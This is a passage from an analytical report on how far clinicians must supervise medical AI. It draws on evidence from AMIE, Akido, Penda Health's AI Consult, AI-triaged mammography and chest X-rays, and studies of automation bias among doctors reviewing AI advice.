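AMIE's first test in a working clinic was more cautious. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. This version could suggest possible diagnoses for the patient to raise with the clinician, who was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

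A supervising doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed, asked to stop, or seemed at risk of clinical harm from the conversation. No supervisor had to stop a chat. Supervisors stepped in with a comment three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming.

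Zero stops in 100 chats is reassuring, but that result would also be quite common if the true rate were one or two in a hundred. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care. Patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

In the study, the first diagnosis on AMIE's list matched the final one, or came very close, for 56% of patients. This figure is easy to misread as the share of patients whom AMIE diagnosed correctly, but the final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 90%. Three doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, with the benefit of any tests and specialist visits in between, while AMIE had only the chat.

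Whether 56% accuracy for the first suggestion is good depends on how the AI is used. A list that includes the right diagnosis nine times out of ten is useful to a doctor who will examine the patient anyway. An autonomous AI that treated patients based only on its first suggestion would have started from the wrong diagnosis in 43 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, although many minor illnesses get better even when misdiagnosed. Doctors also often start with several possibilities, so it would be unfair to compare the 56% with an assumed 100% for them.

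The study also had doctors rate AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the medical record and, in many cases, reading AMIE's transcript. Nobody showed AMIE's plans to the patients or their clinicians, so the study didn't test whether a clinician would have approved them.

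This arrangement certainly took more of doctors' time than it saved. One doctor watched the whole chat and then spoke to the patient, and a second clinician still held the appointment. In the formula, every case counts as both reviewed and escalated. The researchers chose such heavy supervision for safety and describe it as resource-intensive.

Some of AMIE's history-taking might eventually save clinicians time. In interviews, ten clinicians said they could spend more of the visit checking information and discussing what to do, and compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. However, some found it inefficient to look at the same patient twice. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary, partly because staff had to email it. If prior approval had been required, those patients would have had to wait.

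The study followed patients' records for eight weeks to establish diagnoses, but it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) had one, though its main clinical results are again ratings. Clinicians judged the medical safety of the AI conversation favourably at every step in 93.7% of visit-preparation sessions and 96.4% of control sessions. The difference wasn't significant. Doctors weren't asked to approve an AI's treatment plan for a real patient in either study.

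### Clinics where a clinician signs off

Some companies already run such services, though the work required of clinicians varies greatly. Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, answers patients directly, but a doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. The doctor then reviews the whole conversation and writes a summary. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the number of available clinicians limits how far such a service can grow. At K Health, an American virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A clinician reads the transcript and then deals with the patient, so the AI mainly saves the clinician the time of taking a history.

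ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, needs much less supervision. It passes a question to nurse-midwives only when it can't find an answer, and they vote on what the answer should be. Their answers are added to the system, so it should pass on fewer questions over time. But when ASHABot gives a wrong answer instead of passing the question on, nobody checks it, and the health workers who rely on the system have only a few weeks' training.

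At the American company Akido, a medical assistant or community health worker meets the patient in person and follows prompts from the company's software, ScopeAI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. The software listens to the conversation and produces a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of its reasons. A licensed clinician must approve every recommendation, and one clinician can oversee a team of assistants. Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S* reports that in 2026 Akido was extending the software across its 100 clinics.

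Akido's model is probably the closest real example of one doctor supervising many AI consultations. The medical assistant can take a pulse or notice that a patient looks unwell, which a chatbot can't, but the assistant's time costs money. Calculating the gain would require the number of assistants per clinician, the time each approval takes and how often the clinician changes the plan. The expansion to 100 clinics shows that the company thinks the model is profitable, but not that patients do as well as they would with a doctor.

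Regulators have begun to allow such products onto the market. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its software. The company describes it as the first cleared medical device in which a large language model deals with patients directly, according to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026). Clinicians can use it to deploy AI agents that connect to the medical record and carry out certain tasks in a patient's care.

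### The medical agents of June 2026

Two papers published in Nature on 17 June 2026 tested AI on more of a doctor's work than a single conversation. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a patient by chat, orders and interprets tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and arranges admission. The patients were AI programs that answered from the records of real emergency cases.

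On 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis matched the one in the hospital's records 87.8% of the time. Four fully qualified physicians working in the same simulation matched the records 78.1% of the time, and a second group, mostly doctors still in training, did so 71.1% of the time. MIRA also requested physical examinations more often than the doctors did. It was weakest on pneumonia and urinary infections, which the doctors also found hard.

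All the cases came from eight diseases, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Many patients in a real emergency department have something else, or nothing serious, and a system that does well on the eight diseases might still send too many of these people for scans. The doctors had to work through a chat window and never saw a patient. As in the g-AMIE study, this setup suits an AI much better than a doctor.

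The other paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* by Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), extended AMIE to patients who return for several visits. Actors again played the patients. According to Nature Asia's summary, AMIE matched doctors in overall reasoning about treatment, and did better at choosing precise treatments and tests and at following clinical guidelines. The researchers think AMIE needs more work before clinics use it.

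An expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* expects clinicians to keep oversight and make the final decision when such systems reach hospitals. The main comparisons tested AI against doctors, so they can't show how well doctors would supervise it or how long that would take. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, both systems ran on language models that were out of date by publication. Newer models would probably score higher, so the accuracy results probably understate what AI can do now.

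An agent that takes many steps is also harder to supervise than one that drafts a single note, because an early mistake can affect everything after it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested how an AI working through a case responds to an objection to a mistake. After a detailed correction, the AI had fixed the mistake by the next checkpoint in 67% to 79% of cases, depending on where the cases came from. After a bare rejection, it had done so in 16% to 32% of cases, compared with 24% when there was no objection, so rejection alone made almost no difference.

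New and potentially unsafe problems followed 28% to 33% of detailed corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of bare rejections. A doctor who corrects an agent would therefore have to explain what was wrong and then check the case again, and a count of approvals would not include the time this takes. The results are judgements about the AI's decisions on test cases, and no patient's treatment depended on them.

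### Penda Health, where the AI checks the clinician

In the largest trial in this field, the AI supervises the clinician rather than the reverse. The trial took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship, and often have no senior doctor to ask. The clinical officer holds the consultation and makes every decision, while a tool called AI Consult checks the notes in the background.

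AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. It returns a green, yellow or red signal whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or prescription. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must read before continuing, though they can still overrule it. In an early design, the check came only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. A human supervisor who reviews cases at the end of a visit would face the same problem.

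*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians working with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned from the warnings. However, 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

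*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that didn't clear up. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

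Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and said this wasn't statistically significant. Since the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, the safest reading is that the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a small one. Reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. They found no sign that the tool had caused any of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

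An expert panel examined 1,000 red warnings from the AI and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. So even an AI supervisor that is usually right may change little if clinicians can ignore it, which may be one reason why better advice didn't lead to clearly better health.

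AI Consult's supervision of clinicians cost about four cents per patient, but it didn't free up any clinicians. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and if anything was slightly longer with AI. The possible benefit is that patients who would never have seen a senior doctor get something like a senior doctor's second opinion. This is task replacement, with the AI taking over a supervisor's work. The result provides little evidence on whether one doctor can safely supervise many AI consultations.

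The trial does show how hard it will be to settle such questions by counting patients who get better or worse. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care. At the Kenyan trial's enrollment rate, enrolling that many would take more than three years, and clinics would have moved on to newer models long before the results came in.

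## Medical imaging with fewer human readers or none

Radiologists have used software that reads images since the 1990s, while clinics have only begun to try AI that talks to patients. Imaging is therefore the longest-running test of whether the need for supervision stops AI from taking over doctors' work. It is also easier to study than conversation, because a person and a machine can read the same image without involving the patient again.

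### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because a single reader misses some cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 women. Finding each extra cancer therefore takes a lot of reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

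Double reading is itself a form of supervision. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided, and two radiologists discuss doubtful cases at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. Screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so most of this checking confirms that an image is normal.

### One reader or two

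The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southern Sweden, tested whether software could select the images that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The hospital's image archive made the assignment after the mammogram, so neither the woman nor the person taking the image knew which group she was in.

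In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the image unaided before looking at the program's marks on suspicious spots. Their instructions were to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones.

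| Result | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with little change in false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

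Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have harmed the woman. Those that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue are the most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had 68 of these, compared with 45 in the other group. But about half of the increase was in the most aggressive-looking type, and there was no increase in the mildest.

Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, since they include the ones the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range for the difference ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, within the trial's preset limit of a 20% increase. The trial therefore showed that AI was not much worse on this measure, and the apparent improvement could be due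 to chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings, but weaker evidence about replacing the first, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. In a news release quoted in HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows*, Gommers said that the method still needs a radiologist to do the reading. Many Swedish regions have started to use the method, according to Lund University.

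### Mammograms that nobody reads

The trial's figures suggest that the software could replace many more of the radiologists' readings. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group scored between 1 and 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. That is about one cancer for every 5,000 readings, compared with one for every 14 examinations that scored 10. If nobody had read the low-scoring images, radiologists would have done about 80% fewer readings than under double reading, instead of 44% fewer. They would also have missed up to six of the 244 cancers they found.

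*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that tested almost exactly this rule on 31,301 women, using the same version of Transpara. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Two other radiologists read every examination in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone.

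The software cleared 19,917 examinations, or 64%. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy, but it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, an increase larger than the trial's limit. This is a drawback because most women who are recalled don't have cancer.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that ordinary reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy didn't. Radiologists working with the software had looked at the images for 13 of these, more than half, and missed them. The software had cleared the other 11, so nobody would have looked at them.

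Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in women who had tomosynthesis, a newer technique that produces a layered image of the breast. Based on the shares of examinations it cleared, the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about one per 5,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to MASAI's. A hospital that switched to tomosynthesis without changing its rule for clearing examinations could therefore miss several times as many cancers in the unread group.

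### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a natural candidate for the same approach because hospitals take so many and a large share are normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports an X-ray without a radiologist only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads the rest. In April 2022, ChestLink became the first autonomous imaging software with a European class IIb certificate, which allows hospitals to use it without a radiologist's review, according to Oxipit (2025).

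Danish researchers tested a commercial program with this kind of rule on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). The program flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' own radiology reports had identified 72.3%. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because the program also flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays. It correctly cleared only 120 X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, so it would barely have reduced the radiologists' workload.

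The software also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, one in 13 of the 130 that no human would have read. It caught 99.1% of abnormalities, but 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray, so even a low miss rate left a sizable share of abnormal X-rays among those it cleared. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such systems, and its figures show how much the results depend on who is being X-rayed.

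| Study | Abnormal X-rays | Cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays that AI missed | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |
| Moscow check-ups | 45% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,090 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Screening in India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormalities, yet an X-ray it cleared was about as likely to be normal as one cleared in Moscow. A seller could truthfully say that 99.9% of the system's normal reports were right. Anyone deciding whether to leave images unread therefore needs to know both how often a cleared image is abnormal and what share of sick patients have their images cleared.

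Moscow's figures come from actual use on 575,549 X-rays, and the review puts the saving at 43.7% of costs over five months. These figures need some caution, partly because the reviewers work for the Moscow health department's own research centre. The figures also include no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays and a rate of abnormality far above the 1% to 20% that the review gives as usual. Perhaps the study counted every X-ray that went to a radiologist as abnormal. The reviewers rated the certainty of the whole body of evidence as low but still concluded that such systems are ready for clinics.

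The severity of the misses also matters. In a second Danish study, of 1,961 patients, the software could clear between a quarter and half of the unremarkable X-rays with fewer critical misses than the radiology reports. But when the researchers set it to make as many misses as the radiologists, its misses were more dangerous on average. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributed this to the software lacking information that radiologists have about why the patient came in. He concluded that software working alone must be more sensitive than a radiologist, and that hospitals should test their chosen threshold on new patients before using it widely.

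Use of ChestLink seems to have grown slowly since its certification. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas that takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year and uses ChestLink for employees' and drivers' check-ups, so that healthy people can go home quickly. Norway's first pilot, which Oxipit announced in June 2025, began with radiologists reviewing every ChestLink report, and the hospital trust described use without review as a future goal. Obuchowicz and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that a physician makes the final decision in all reported uses of imaging AI. That is true of most hospitals, but Moscow is an exception and Kaunas probably is too.

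### Diabetic eyes and skin lesions

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and early treatment can save the patient's sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for this damage in photographs that a nurse or assistant can take in an ordinary clinic. If the software finds more than mild damage, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient comes back in a year and no specialist sees the photographs.

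This rule gives the software more responsibility than ChestLink has. ChestLink hands uncertain X-rays to a human reader, but IDx-DR returns a result for every eye it can photograph well enough. The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes. According to Sánchez, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would send about 250 to a specialist and clear 750, including 26 with the disease.

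A miss rate of one in eight would be alarming for breast cancer, but it is more tolerable in diabetic eye screening because the damage usually develops over years and the patient should be tested again in twelve months. However, software that overlooked something in one photograph may well overlook it in the next. Many people with diabetes also never see an eye specialist for screening. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, mentions that patients can now have the test in grocery stores, which reaches some people who would otherwise go untested.

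The UK's National Health Service uses AI in a similar way to check for skin cancer. When a family doctor suspects cancer, the mole or patch is photographed through a magnifying lens, and a program called DERM assesses the picture. If a hospital lets DERM work autonomously, patients whose lesions it classes as benign can leave the urgent cancer queue without a dermatologist looking at the picture. Everyone else goes on to a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, allowed hospitals to use DERM while they collected more evidence.

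The miss rate is harder to establish for skin lesions than for chest X-rays. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a missed cancer is found only if the patient returns or appears in a cancer registry. The software also assesses only the lesion in the photograph, whereas a dermatologist examining the patient might notice a worse one elsewhere on the body.

### Sorting cases by certainty

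All these systems except IDx-DR sort images by score. The hospital sets a threshold, and images that score below it get fewer human readers or none. Most screening images are normal, and many of those are easy to recognize as normal, so even a fairly cautious threshold can save a lot of work.

An AI can improve screening without being better than radiologists overall. A German study trained an AI on mammograms from the national screening programme and compared three ways of reading them. The AI alone detected 84.6% of cancers in the test set, while the average radiologist detected about 87%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that screening worked better than either when the AI cleared the images it was surest about and helped radiologists with the rest. The AI's weaker performance came partly from hard images, which it didn't have to decide alone under this arrangement.

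Replacing one reader with AI for every image is a cruder approach. In a study of more than 249,000 Danish mammograms, replacing the second radiologist cut readings by 48.7% but slightly reduced the share of cancers found, according to RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography*. Replacing the first radiologist instead reduced readings by about as much and kept detection steady. The study applied the AI to old images, so the radiologists couldn't respond to its findings.

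A hospital can adjust the amount of supervision by changing the threshold. In the second Danish X-ray study, doing so raised the share of unremarkable X-rays that could go unread by a clinician from 24.5% to 52.7%. A hospital could start with a cautious threshold and relax it as evidence came in. This bears on the first premise of the argument against replacement, because a clinician may be necessary for one chest X-ray and unnecessary for the next, even when the same software has read both.

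This depends on the software's confidence being reliable. A program can give a confident score to a kind of image that was rare in its training data, as the missed tomosynthesis cancers suggest. The approach is probably harder to apply to a conversation with a patient, because an AI that has failed to ask about fainting has no image from which to detect the omission.

### Errors in the unread cases

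Having radiologists read a random sample of the images that the software clears is a poor safeguard against rare errors. In Córdoba there were 11 known cancers among 19,917 cleared examinations. A radiologist who read one in 20 of these would read about 1,000 and more likely than not find no cancer. If the software then deteriorated and missed three times as many cancers, the sample would probably contain one or two, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

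Cancer registries do better because they cover everyone. MASAI's researchers could count the cancers that appeared between screenings because Sweden records diagnoses, but their final results came out three years after the last woman joined the trial. A hospital that updates its software every year would always be learning about an old version. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test new versions on images whose outcomes they already know. That would catch a version that read those images worse than its predecessor, but not one that failed on a new type of scanner.

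Updates can also improve one kind of performance and leave another unchanged. In Norwegian tests, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The figure stayed at about 45% for cancers that appeared between screenings, so the new version was no better at picking out the women whose cancers radiologists had missed.

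Vasilev and colleagues suggest having two different AI systems read every image and sending it to a radiologist if either flags it. They project that this would save 40.4% of costs in Moscow, compared with 43.7% for one system. They also expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors, which seems too optimistic because two programs trained on similar images are likely to miss some of the same faint tumours, as two radiologists do.

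Human reading isn't safe by default either. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of cancers found between screenings had been clearly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Under double reading, two radiologists had usually looked at those images. Cases that no human reads would need a higher standard if errors in them were both more severe and harder to discover. The Danish results suggest this might be true for chest X-rays.

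### Readers left with the hard cases

When software handles the easy images, cancer is more common among those left for radiologists. In Córdoba, standard reading found one cancer for every 158 examinations. Under the AI strategy, radiologists read about a third of the examinations and found one cancer for every 50 they read. They also recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read, compared with under 5% in standard reading.

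This could make radiologists better readers. Vasilev and colleagues argue that reading one normal X-ray after another leads radiologists to stop looking too soon, and a reader who sees cancer three times as often has more reason to stay alert. But difficult images presumably take longer to read, and more recalls mean more follow-up appointments, so a 64% cut in readings probably saves less than 64% of radiologists' time. Escalated patients posed the same problem in the worked example for AI consultations.

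Training could be a bigger difficulty. Radiologists learn what normal looks like from thousands of normal images. In MASAI, only readers with more than two years' experience could read alone, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five. They had gained that experience before AI started sorting the images. If the next generation sees mostly suspicious images, hospitals may have to add normal ones back into their training. Another risk is deskilling, where experienced doctors lose a skill by relying on a machine.

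### Hinton's forecast and the demand for radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

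The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, though inflation accounts for much of the rise. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024. Wachter's difficulty in hiring radiologists in San Francisco is consistent with these figures.

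People who think AI will only ever assist doctors often cite these figures, but the figures have several possible explanations with different implications.

One possible explanation is that demand for scans has grown faster than software has saved work. Recent guidelines recommend extending mammograms to women in their forties and early seventies, which will add to the screening workload in Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In that case, AI may already be doing work that would otherwise have needed more radiologists, without this showing up in the number employed.

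The law is another reason radiologists are still involved. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established legal requirements, whereas the legal position of AI reading alone is uncertain. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want more legal research before any mammograms go unread by a radiologist. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because ChestLink had held its European certificate for three years when Norway began its pilot, and the hospital still chose to have radiologists check the reports first.

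The products have also been narrow. When Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, agreed to buy Oxipit, it observed that most imaging AI flags findings or takes measurements and doesn't replace any part of the report. ChestLink does replace part of it, but only for normal X-rays, and that kind of rule would have removed less than a tenth of the work in the Danish hospitals. This narrowness is probably the most important reason so far, but it is also the one most likely to weaken, since newer AI models can draft reports on abnormal scans too.

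Radiologists also do much besides read scans. They take tissue samples, choose the right scan, and discuss results with surgeons and patients. If a radiologist spends a third of the week reading and AI removes 44% of that reading, it frees about 15% of the week. A hospital with a long waiting list can easily fill that time. Gommers hopes that radiologists will use it for other clinical work, so that patients wait less.

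Hinton was therefore wrong about training, at least for radiologists who started in 2016, but much less wrong about software's ability to read scans. Software can already clear some images at least as safely as radiologists do, and in MASAI it cut the number of readings by almost half without making screening worse. Whether that eventually reduces the number of radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order and how much of radiologists' other work AI learns to do. A hospital where demand has stopped growing could use the same software to employ fewer people, even if a radiologist still had to read every suspicious scan.

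## Whether supervising doctors catch the AI's errors

The argument against replacement is that AI makes mistakes, so a doctor must check its work. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians review and approve what medical AI produces, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this approach relies too heavily on individual clinicians, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports.

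How well the safeguard works depends on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the supervising doctor corrects. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. If the doctor catches nine errors in ten, wrong decisions reach 1% of patients. If the doctor catches one in three, they reach almost 7%, which isn't much better than the 10% they would reach with no doctor checking.

### One error a day

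Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and a doctor reviews 100 cases a day. On average, the doctor will encounter one error a day among 99 correct decisions. On more than a third of days, there will be no errors. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000 cases, the doctor will encounter an error about once every two working weeks.

Doctors find it hard to stay alert under these conditions. A doctor who has just read 500 correct prescription renewals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. A missed error usually has no immediate consequence. The patient may fall ill months later and see someone else, so the doctor may never learn that their checking has become careless.

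Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. If that is right, telling doctors to be more careful won't help much unless they also have less to do.

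Rare errors also make each catch expensive. The doctor's time per error caught is:

minutes per error caught = v / (r·c)

If each review takes 3 minutes, the AI errs in 1% of cases and the doctor catches a third of its errors, the doctor spends 15 hours reviewing for each error caught. If the AI errs in only 0.1% of cases, that rises to 150 hours, even if the doctor stays just as alert. The reviews could still be worthwhile if the errors are deadly, but hardly if most of them are trivial.

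### Doctors tested with planted errors

Researchers usually plant errors because real ones are rare. The experiment closest to prior approval, by Biro and colleagues (2025), is summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

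A catch rate of one in three is poor, and more than a fifth of the drafts in the test were wrong. Doctors would probably be less alert if only one draft in 100 were wrong. But no real patients were waiting for these replies, and some doctors might take more care with real patients.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

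*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The planted suggestion was ALS, which is fatal, and it cited an electrical test of her muscles that wasn't in the case.

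The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those with some flawed advice averaged 73.3% for reasoning, and their first choice was correct in 76.1% of cases. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the misled group must have averaged about 62% for reasoning on the other three. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

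As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 11.6-point difference could be due to sound advice helping the other group. Physicians with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

An earlier American study did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians in 13 states assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice also pushed their accuracy below where it had started.

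### Experience and missed alarms

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much experience protects a reviewer. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

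| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

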